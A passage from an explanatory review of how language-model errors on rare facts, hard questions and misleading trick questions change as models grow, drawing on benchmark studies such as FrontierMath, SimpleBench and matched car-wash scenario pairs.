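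The two topics also make the effect of rarity look larger than it was for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each score comes from at most ten references, and across all 24 topics the rank correlation between the model's scores and topic frequency was 0.02, compared with 0.55 for the median model. Smith and colleagues think the correlation was low because DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the maximum score on most topics. The task is also harder for a tiny topic. A model can name the ten most famous papers on climate change, but ten papers on rural school dropout are almost a third of the catalogue's papers on that topic.

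The main problem with using the formula to compare rare and common facts is that it assumes both gain equally from scale. It adds a term for size to a term for frequency, so a tenfold increase in size adds 1.48 to the log-odds for every topic, common or rare. The researchers did not report testing whether the fit improves when the effect of size can differ between common and rare topics.

The formula also leaves 40% of the variation in scores unexplained, with model size accounting for 42% and topic frequency for 18%. Among models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 only 0.05, so a model's training can matter a lot.

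Smith co-founded SourceVerify and would profit from its success. The other four authors checked the service without using Smith's ratings. It agreed with human reviewers in 94% of 301 ratings and never accepted a fabricated reference, so Smith's conflict of interest probably didn't affect the results much.

The study also offers evidence that doesn't depend on the formula. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model was recalling less-cited papers, not just getting more details right about the same famous ones.

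### Seven tiers of obscurity

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers, ranging from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. The test covers many more kinds of fact than scholarly references do. The table shows results for five models.

| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
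|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 billion | 99% | 99% | 81% | 57% | 22% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 99% | 99% | 90% | 80% | 51% | 21% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking | 1.6 trillion | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 18% |

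Across 93 open models, ten times as many parameters raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points in tier 4, 8 in tier 6 and 2 in tier 7. On these figures, size hardly seems to help with the most obscure facts.

Between the 71-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the odds of a right answer improved more for obscure facts than for those in tier 3. They rose about 8-fold in tier 3, 18-fold in tier 4, 19-fold in tier 5, 16-fold in tier 6 and 11-fold in tier 7. However, the error ratio between tiers 6 and 3 rose from 5 to about 18, so by that measure the obscure facts fell far behind. With thinking switched off, DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse and the odds rose only two- to fourfold, but the gains in tiers 6 and 7 were still no smaller than in tier 3.

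Li sorted the questions by which models failed them, which builds part of this pattern into the test. Six "landmark" models of increasing size answered every question. A question went into tier 4, for instance, if a 235-billion-parameter model got it right and a 32-billion-parameter one got it wrong, so accuracy in tier 4 is almost bound to rise between those sizes. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six failed. The tiers therefore don't measure rarity very well. Tier 3, for example, includes both the date of the Battle of Hastings and the founding year of Hunan Normal University.

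A fact can also be rare even when its subject is famous. In Li's questions about institutions and places, models could name 30% of the obscure ones and date 26%, compared with 73% and 47% of the prominent ones. People often write about a famous bridge without saying when it opened. Something similar may explain why so few models in Mosolova and Seddah's quiz identified what was on Katniss's pin.

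### Equal size, newer models

If better training let models store more facts in the same number of parameters, newer models should recall more than older ones of equal size. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This is consistent with no improvement, and even the top of the interval is about 4 points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models of equal size gained about 2 points a month.

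One explanation is limited storage. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in controlled experiments that language models store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, so a model needs at least four or five parameters to store one. A better method of reasoning can help with thousands of questions, but it doesn't supply individual facts such as the year a particular museum opened.

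Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) also re-analysed the trend over time in several ways and found no meaningful gain among models of equal size. Their critique, *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, examined the first version of Li's paper, from April 2026. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the scoring code didn't match the paper's description. Li had used the test to estimate the sizes of closed models, and their corrections lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't estimate these sizes reliably. The figures above come from Li's revised version, which drops 89 faulty questions and changes the scoring.

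Both versions measure recall, not how well a model avoids false statements. In the revised version, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of tier 5 questions and the older model declined only 15%, so Sonnet 4 may well be able to recall just as much. When GPT-4.1 failed on questions in the three most obscure tiers, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time. When the smaller GPT-5 models failed on these questions, they gave a wrong answer only 3% to 4% of the time and otherwise declined to answer.

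### Rare words and more text

Most of these comparisons vary model size. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the amount of training text. It compares small models, with roughly 125 million parameters, that other researchers had trained on either 10 million or 100 million words.

One test of whether a model has learned the meanings of "cat" and "boat" used a sentence about a cat sleeping on a mat and one about a boat sailing on the sea, along with versions that swapped the two nouns. The model passed if it gave the sensible sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones. Other questions tested grammar. Random guessing would score 50%.

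With 10 million words of training text, average accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on the rarest words than on the most frequent ones, and with 100 million words it was 16 points lower. The gap narrowed mostly in grammar. On questions about agreement, such as whether a verb matches its subject, it shrank from 13 to 8 points, while on word meanings it narrowed only from 32 to 29.

Models trained on the larger text also did better on rare words that had appeared equally often in both texts. Unlike in Hutter's lookup table, more data can therefore help with a rare word even if none of the new text contains it. It probably helps less with an arbitrary fact such as a birthday.

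Model design also mattered more for rare words. In the tests of meaning, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as large on the rarest words as on the most frequent ones.

### Looking facts up instead

A model with a search tool often doesn't need to store rare facts. When Mallen and colleagues added the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph to each question, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without search on the 4,000 least popular questions.

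But the retrieved paragraphs also made large models worse on questions about popular subjects, because some of the paragraphs were misleading. Suppose a search finds a useful paragraph 80% of the time, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time with a useful paragraph and 10% of the time with a useless one. It is then right 78% of the time. That is a large improvement if it would otherwise recall the fact 19% of the time, but a loss if it would otherwise recall it 95% of the time. Mallen and colleagues got better results by searching only when the subject was unpopular. Current models are probably better at ignoring a bad paragraph, which would make the loss smaller.

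Algayres and colleagues saw the same trade-off in 2025. They put a training sentence containing the rare word in front of each test sentence. This raised accuracy on meaning by about 5 points on average for words that had appeared fewer than eight times, but lowered accuracy for more frequent words.

Search works especially well for checking facts that a good catalogue covers. When Smith and colleagues tested SourceVerify, the service confirmed 89% of the real references and none of the fabricated ones. Every real reference it missed contained a mistake, such as a wrong year or co-author. A model that checked its references this way would catch nearly all the invented ones, but it would also reject a few real ones that contain errors.

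Looking facts up works less well when the source is wrong. Li compared obscure entries in Wikidata, the open database behind many of the questions, with other sources. In small samples, all the entries for where a river ends were correct, as were about 95% of founding years, but only 25% of company headquarters were, often because the company had moved. Shared names also cause problems. Sturb and LawrenceC found that 25% of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations, so a search for the name alone could easily return facts about the wrong person.

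A model also has to detect when it should search. One that nearly always guesses, as GPT-4.1 did on obscure questions, gives little sign of which facts it can't recall. The developer could make it search every time, but bad search results could then spoil answers it would otherwise have got right. Kandpal and colleagues found that even models with a retrieval system did slightly worse on facts that few documents mention.

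## Test scores sorted by how hard the questions are

Anagrams and long chains of reasoning are hard because of the work they take, so a search tool that can supply missing facts is little help with them. Several research groups have sorted test questions by difficulty to see where models improve as they get larger. Models generally improve on hard questions as well as easy ones, but the evidence is mixed on whether they improve more slowly on the hard ones.

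### Errors at every level of difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

The five tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words of 3 to 20 letters, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering multiple-choice science questions and reorganising information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. For most tasks, Zhou and colleagues found a simple feature, such as the number of carries in a sum, that matched how hard people expected a question to be. They then used a survey to convert each feature to a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling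 "efe" rates 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 rates 35.

Models made more mistakes on harder questions, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

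Zhou and colleagues split each task's questions into 30 equal groups by difficulty, so if a task is hard throughout, even its easiest group is hard. The three geography questions they give as examples all rate above 91 for difficulty. Anagrams are also an odd test, because language models read text in pieces that usually contain several letters. Each question came in 15 phrasings, and models without later training on instructions or human feedback could answer some easy questions only in certain phrasings.

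The study also counted how often models avoided a question, either by declining or by producing text that wasn't an answer. Early models did this often and GPT-4 hardly ever did, but many of the answers that replaced these non-answers were wrong. Among models without the later training, the shares of right and wrong answers both rose with training compute. So whether errors grew or shrank with scale depends on whether a non-answer counts as an error.

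Models also didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. This probably has more to do with how developers trained them than with their size. Zhou and colleagues point out that training usually penalised hedged answers. In Li's test of obscure facts, the smaller GPT-5 models mostly declined to answer when they couldn't give the right answer.

In a separate survey, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. They rarely missed mistakes in easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

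In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found similar failures in four newer models. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They picked these examples by hand, so the examples can't show how often such failures happen.

Current models answer nearly all the hard questions in the science task correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level questions that Zhou and colleagues used. It got about eight of the 198 questions wrong. This score doesn't show whether models still make occasional mistakes on short anagrams and simple sums, though a model that can run code no longer has to do the sums itself.

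### Failing the easier twin

Comparing a short anagram with a long one is imperfect because they involve different words. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, make a cleaner comparison with a test called ConsisEval, which pairs each of 732 easy problems in mathematics, programming and following instructions with a harder version. GPT-4 drafted the harder versions, and human annotators checked and corrected them.

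One easy problem is to find the number of bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows, and the solver must find the number of windows. Solving it requires every step of the easier problem and at least one more.

The main measure is the probability that a model solves the easier problem in a pair, given that it solves the harder one. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 92.2%, so it failed the easier problem about 8% of the time when it solved the harder one. In mathematics this failure rate was 3.2%, only slightly below its 3.8% failure rate on all the easy problems.

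The mistakes look like slips. In one, GPT-4 correctly planned to use a dancer's time on Tuesday and then used Thursday's. In another, it reached the right answer and carried on with an unnecessary step. People also make careless mistakes, but Yang and colleagues didn't test any people, so it is unclear how these failure rates compare with theirs.

ConsisEval is also useful for comparing rates of improvement, because its difficulty levels don't depend on which questions the models failed. The table compares the smallest and largest models in four families on the mathematics problems. The error ratios and odds are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

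| Models | Errors, easy | Errors, hard | Error ratio | Odds of being right, easy | Odds of being right, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | 65.7% to 29.5% | 95.3% to 76.8% | 1.5 to 2.6 | up 4.6-fold | up 6.1-fold |
| Llama 3, 8 to 70 billion | 22.2% to 5.1% | 61.7% to 19.2% | 2.8 to 3.8 | up 5.3-fold | up 6.8-fold |
| Qwen1.5, 7 to 72 billion | 31.4% to 9.4% | 65.3% to 24.3% | 2.1 to 2.6 | up 4.4-fold | up 5.9-fold |
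| DeepSeek, 7 to 67 billion | 31.0% to 9.8% | 79.2% to 33.1% | 2.6 to 3.4 | up 4.1-fold | up 7.7-fold |

In all four families, the error ratio rose as models grew, so hard problems made up a growing share of the mistakes. But the odds of a right answer rose more on hard problems than on easy ones, so larger models show no particular weakness on the hard problems. In programming and instruction-following, the odds rose more on hard problems in four of the eight comparisons.

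The easy problems may have been in some models' training data, because they came from public tests, while their harder counterparts were new. OpenAI reported that a quarter of the programming problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data. Such overlap would inflate both the easy scores and the consistency scores.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,500 school mathematics problems, varying the proportion of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that proportion, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems worked better than hard problems alone.

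### Scores that fall before they rise

Comparing one small model with one large one can miss a dip in scores at sizes in between. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked at the scores of 56 models with very different amounts of training compute on six multiple-choice tests. One of the tests was MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on school, university and professional subjects.

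Their main measure is not accuracy but a score based on p, the probability a model gives to the right option:

score = −(1 − p)².

A perfect answer scores 0, and an answer that spreads the probability evenly over four options scores −0.56. Unlike accuracy, this score can change even if the model's preferred option stays the same. Wu and Lo sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by the average score of models below the size at which overall accuracy starts to climb steeply.

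As compute increased, the score on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, while the score on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Wu and Lo also report U-shaped and inverted-U curves for accuracy. These opposite movements can cancel out in an average. If p rises from 25% to 35% on the easy half of a test and falls from 25% to 15% on the hard half, the average stays at 25%. Once both halves improve, the average suddenly climbs, which may explain some of the abrupt gains that researchers call emergent abilities.

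One of the hardest questions asks how heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question had said "does". They gave only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", less than an equal split across the options would give it. The question is misleading because a model that has learned a little physics but fails to account for "doesn't" will do worse than one that has learned nothing.

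But the method of sorting may create part of the pattern. Larger models will tend to do better on a group that contains the smaller models' worst questions, as they would on any test built from one model's failures. The easy group has the opposite problem. One of its questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The right answer is 90%, which few people would know, yet smaller models gave it a probability of 44%. It was the first option, so the models may have favoured whatever came first. Wu and Lo instead suggest that the dip on easy questions comes from overfitting, where a model fits accidental details of its training data.

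The dip on misleading questions has better support. Wu and Lo cite NeQA, a test made by adding negations to ordinary science questions. Nobody chose those questions based on which ones small models failed, but as models grew, performance still fell below random guessing before it recovered.

### Repeated mistakes and occasional slips

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how two kinds of error change as models grow. Some errors tend to repeat on every attempt, and others vary between attempts. For example, a model that overlooks the word "doesn't" in a problem will probably give the same wrong answer each time, while one that mixes up Tuesday and Thursday may get the problem right on the next attempt.

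Hägele and colleagues gave 5,700 MMLU questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions. The researchers then sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lowest on the questions with the longest reasoning, and models of different sizes tended to reason longest about the same questions.

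"Hard" here therefore means that a model needs a lot of text to work out an answer, not that people find the question hard. On GPQA, models reasoned at about the same length in the three categories that experts rated hardest.

The next step was to split each model's error into **bias**, the error in its typical answer, and **variance**, the scatter of individual answers around it. If y is the right answer, f the probabilities a model gives in one attempt and f̄ a kind of average of f over all attempts, the main version of the split is

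average error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term is bias and the second is variance. Hägele and colleagues also used a version based on squared distances, which gave similar results and is easier to work through by hand.

Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and the model picks it with probability q. In the squared-error version, the total error is 2q, the sum of a bias of 2q² and a variance of 2q(1 − q).

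| Chance of the wrong answer | Total error | Bias | Variance | Variance's share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues report that accuracy improved fastest on the hardest group of questions, where it had the most room to rise. The results for bias and variance, which use the divergence measure, look less favourable. As models grew, bias fell at a similar proportional rate in every group. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but much more slowly on hard ones. In the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

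The two findings are compatible. If bias falls equally fast on all questions but variance falls more slowly on hard ones, total error must shrink by a smaller proportion on the hard questions, though accuracy can still rise by the most percentage points there.

The growing share of variance is less worrying than the paper's title suggests. In the worked example, when a model improves from 50% wrong to 10% wrong, its variance falls from 0.50 to 0.18, but variance's share of its error rises from 50% to 90%. A model that is learning to answer hard questions correctly most of the time would show the same pattern. On easy questions, variance's share fell as models got larger, perhaps because most of the occasional mistakes had disappeared and the remaining errors were on questions the model always got wrong, including some with faulty answer keys.

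The trend on the hardest questions is also noisy. It appeared in Qwen3 on both MMLU and GPQA, and in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3 on MMLU.

The evidence that long reasoning goes with inconsistent answers is stronger. For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because each question appears in both groups.

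Variance is easier to reduce than bias if the model can attempt the task again. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging can therefore reduce the part of the error that shrinks most slowly with model size on hard questions.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't help with a mistake it always makes, and asking a different model may not help either. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), models from different families scored close to the maximum but gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions. Many of the errors involved probability calculations or knowledge that was still changing.

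### Research-level mathematics

Scores have risen quickly on the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the top tier, Tier 4, as research-level mathematics. The best Tier 4 score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Progress should have been slower if scale did little for hard questions.

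Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, solving six of the 48 problems in each of two runs. Together the runs solved eight different problems, a third more than either run alone, so the model failed some problems in one run that it solved in the other. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

The scores before and after June 2026 are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 12of the problems were corrected and seven more were removed. But these changes can't account for the rise. Even if no model could have solved any of those 19 problems at launch, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 8% on the other 29. Astra's 97.6% means that it missed one of the 41 remaining problems.

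OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, but there is no sign that the access helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI withheld, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected set.

Errors have fallen much faster on Tier 4 than on GPQA Diamond, which is easier for people. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the error rate fell from 17.0% to 2.4% on Tier 4 and from 5.4% to 4.0% on GPQA Diamond, so the ratio of the Tier 4 rate to the GPQA Diamond rate dropped from about 3 to 0.6. The 0.6 is very uncertain because it rests on a single Tier 4 mistake, and faulty questions may account for some of the remaining GPQA Diamond errors, but errors clearly fell at least as fast on the harder test.

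This is strong evidence that AI errors can shrink fast even on questions that people, including research mathematicians, find hard. Developers also changed the training and the thinking time between these models, so the results don't show the effect of model size alone.

Each Tier 4 problem also specifies what it asks for and has a definite answer that a computer can check. Reasoning training rewards models for solving this kind of problem. A patient with unusual symptoms doesn't come with a complete list of the relevant facts, and the car-wash question is hard only because a familiar answer is tempting. Rapid progress on FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence about how models will do on either.

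Progress on one test of expert knowledge doesn't guarantee progress on another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1, which scored lower than Astra on Tier 4, scored 65.0%.

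## Questions whose familiar wording points to the wrong answer

Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to drive, because the car has to be there. This requires no advanced knowledge, but walking is the usual answer for a short trip. Questions like this test whether a model can set aside an answer that is usually right. Larger models might plausibly be worse at this, because they learn common patterns better and so may follow them more firmly in the few cases where the patterns fail.

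### Errors that grew with model size

*Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen. They tested models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 on sentences like "few squirrels gather nails", which is sensible, and "few squirrels gather nuts", which is not. All the models had trouble with "few", and larger ones did worse. Michaelov thinks this was because the larger models had learned more firmly that squirrels go with nuts, which led them to the wrong word, and not because they were worse at handling "few" itself.

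Errors therefore grow if the familiar pattern gets stronger faster than the model's ability to correct for it. Suppose the log-odds of a wrong answer equal the strength of the pattern minus the strength of the correction. With invented numbers:

| Model | Pattern | Correction | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Large | 4 | 6 | 12% |

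Both strengths grow at every step, yet errors rise before they fall.

TruthfulQA, a set of over 800 questions that people often get wrong because of false beliefs, was an early example of larger models doing worse. They generally gave fewer correct answers because they had learned popular misconceptions from their training text. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for other tasks on which larger models did worse. According to Communications of the ACM, no entry demonstrated real-world harm convincingly enough to win first or second prize, but 11 won $5,000 each.

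The organisers found four causes. Some models answered an easier question that resembled the real one, and some picked up an accidental pattern in the examples they were given. Others imitated mistakes in their training text or repeated a familiar phrase when instructed to do something different.

Other researchers then found that performance improved again in still larger models on tasks such as NeQA's negated science questions, though Ameya Prabhu, one of the organisers, stressed that this happened on only some of the tasks.

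Results on cognitive reflection tests followed a similar pattern. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that OpenAI's models gave the intuitive wrong answer more often as they grew, until the ChatGPT models, which mostly answered correctly.

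### Trick questions across three years of models

SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions, covers enough models to show a longer trend. It has 213 questions with six options each, and every model attempts each question five times, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The 2024 and 2025 scores below come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The 2026 scores come from a copy of the leaderboard in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) and, for Gemini, from a newsletter by Doroshenko.

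| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 17.8% | GPT-5: 56.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 83.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 23.5% | Claude 4 Opus: 58.8% | Claude Fable 5.1: 86.6% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 27.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 79.6% |

Nine people averaged 83.7% on this test, so the best models now do about as well as people. A difference of three points means little with a sample this small.

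Random guessing would score 16.7%. GPT-4o barely beat that, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which suggests that the wrong options misled it. Reasoning training probably explains part of the later rise, but small reasoning models gained much less from it. o3-mini scored 22.8%, compared with 53.1% for o3.

SimpleBench has no plain versions of its questions, so it can't show whether errors on misleading questions fell faster or slower than errors on ordinary ones. The project has also published a question set, so developers could train on similar puzzles.

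*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) sorts 100 brainteasers into 20 kinds of trap. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% when it could think at length. The eight models tested averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, but only 40% on those where an object has to be present, such as returning a rental car to an office across the street. Tang suggests that the growth questions were easy because the training text contained classic examples, such as the lily pads that double every day.

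Each kind of trap has only five questions. Tang describes ten attempts at each question but gives a total of 300 answers per model, which works out to three per question. The score for one model on one kind of trap is therefore probably based on 15 answers.

### The car wash before and after it became famous

The car wash question first appeared on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026. It soon drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Any model trained after that could simply have learned to answer "drive".

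The best evidence of real progress therefore comes from Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published four days after the post. The models tested were already on the market, so they can't have learned the answer from the discussion. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.5 never chose driving and Opus 4.6 always did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it four times and Gemini 3 Pro every time.

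Newer models did not always do better, though. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is older and cheaper than Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right every time. People also made mistakes, with 71.5% of 10,000 choosing the right answer, which was to drive.

A right answer doesn't prove that a model detected the problem. On the first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further attempts, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

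The surrounding instructions also affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question along with a reasoning template called STAR. With the template alone, the model recommended driving in all 20 attempts. When the template was part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, the model recommended driving in either none or six of 20 attempts, depending on the version of the prompt.

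Many models still got the car-wash question wrong after it became well known. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models by the company that ran Wunderlich's test, found that 22 answered "walk" and 12 correctly answered "drive".

### Does the answer change when the reason goes away?

A model could also answer the car wash question correctly by always recommending driving. Li and colleagues tested for this by asking questions in pairs. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they can walk, so a model that understands the problem should change its answer.

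They first measured how strongly distance, compared with the need for the car, influenced the answers of seven open models. They calculated the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" for a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking to get coffee makes less sense as the distance grows, but distance shouldn't affect the answer for the car wash, because the car has to be there.

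In every model, however, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. Making the destination a car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a nearby car wash, and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The pattern and the correction seem to add together, much as in the invented example above.

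The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving mainly because distance had little effect on its choice. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its log-odds of walking were only 0.9, a 71% chance. Subtracting its average shift of 2.5 for the car wash gives −1.6, or a 17% chance of walking. This preference for driving is fragile. In Wunderlich's test, where the same model had to give a reason along with its choice, it chose driving only once in ten attempts.

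Li and colleagues then tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that human raters had checked. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", and a lamp is light enough to carry. The middle column covers the 16 scenarios where something has to be present, as at the car wash.

| Model | Right when the hidden reason applies | Right when something must be present | Right when the reason is gone |
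|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 48% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | not given | 90% |

Opus 4.6 shows the clearest real gain, because it was available before the car wash question became famous and was right on all the scenarios of that kind. But all ten models made more mistakes when the hidden reason was removed than when it applied. Opus 4.6 took the cautious option in 18% of the cases that didn't call for it, so its perfect score on the misleading versions overstates how well it can tell when the hidden reason applies.

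Fixes also need to be tested on matched pairs. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, its score rose by 9 points on an earlier, less tightly controlled set of questions. On the matched pairs, the same instruction made the model slightly worse at telling the two versions apart, because it chose the cautious option more often when caution was unnecessary.

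Wu and colleagues also found that warnings about impossible tasks greatly improved scores on their trap questions. But every question in that test contains a trap, so a warning that made a model treat every question as a trap would raise scores just as much.

Their test shows that recent progress extends beyond the car wash question. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, against 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and its largest gains were on impossible timings and invalid substitutes, such as a photograph of banknotes. Training on the car wash question probably doesn't explain those gains. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, against 41.2% for GPT-5.4, and gained most on missing prerequisites. Those are arguably the traps most like the car wash question, so that question's fame could have contributed to the gain.

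Models also fell for more traps when a question contained more irrelevant numbers. But Li and colleagues found that an irrelevant remark about the colour of a couch's fabric made almost no difference. Extra detail probably does the most harm when it leads models to do the wrong calculation.

Some of these failures aren't due to missing knowledge. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 recognised the trap and carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues retested answers of this kind from four models, either by pointing out the trap or by asking about the relevant fact on its own, and the models corrected over 90% of them. The retest is only weak evidence about the answers it excluded, those that showed no sign of noticing the trap, which made up 31% of Opus 4.7's total.

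### A patient with no brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions in which following the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. Psychologists call fixation on a familiar pattern the Einstellung effect, and have found it even in chess experts.

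One question describes a patient who has no brain, takes an anticoagulant (a drug that reduces clotting) and is lethargic. In an ordinary exam question, the anticoagulant and lethargy would point to bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o also treated an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as evidence of a possible bleed.

A patient with no brain can't have a brain bleed, and the EEG could hardly be normal. Nothing in the question indicates whether the lethargy is new. The right choice is therefore to ask about the patient's history before considering treatment.

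The logic is weaker than it looks, because blood vessels in the membranes around the brain can also bleed inside the skull. Other questions are more realistic. In one, a patient appears unconscious, and the right first step is to try to wake them. In another, involving an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

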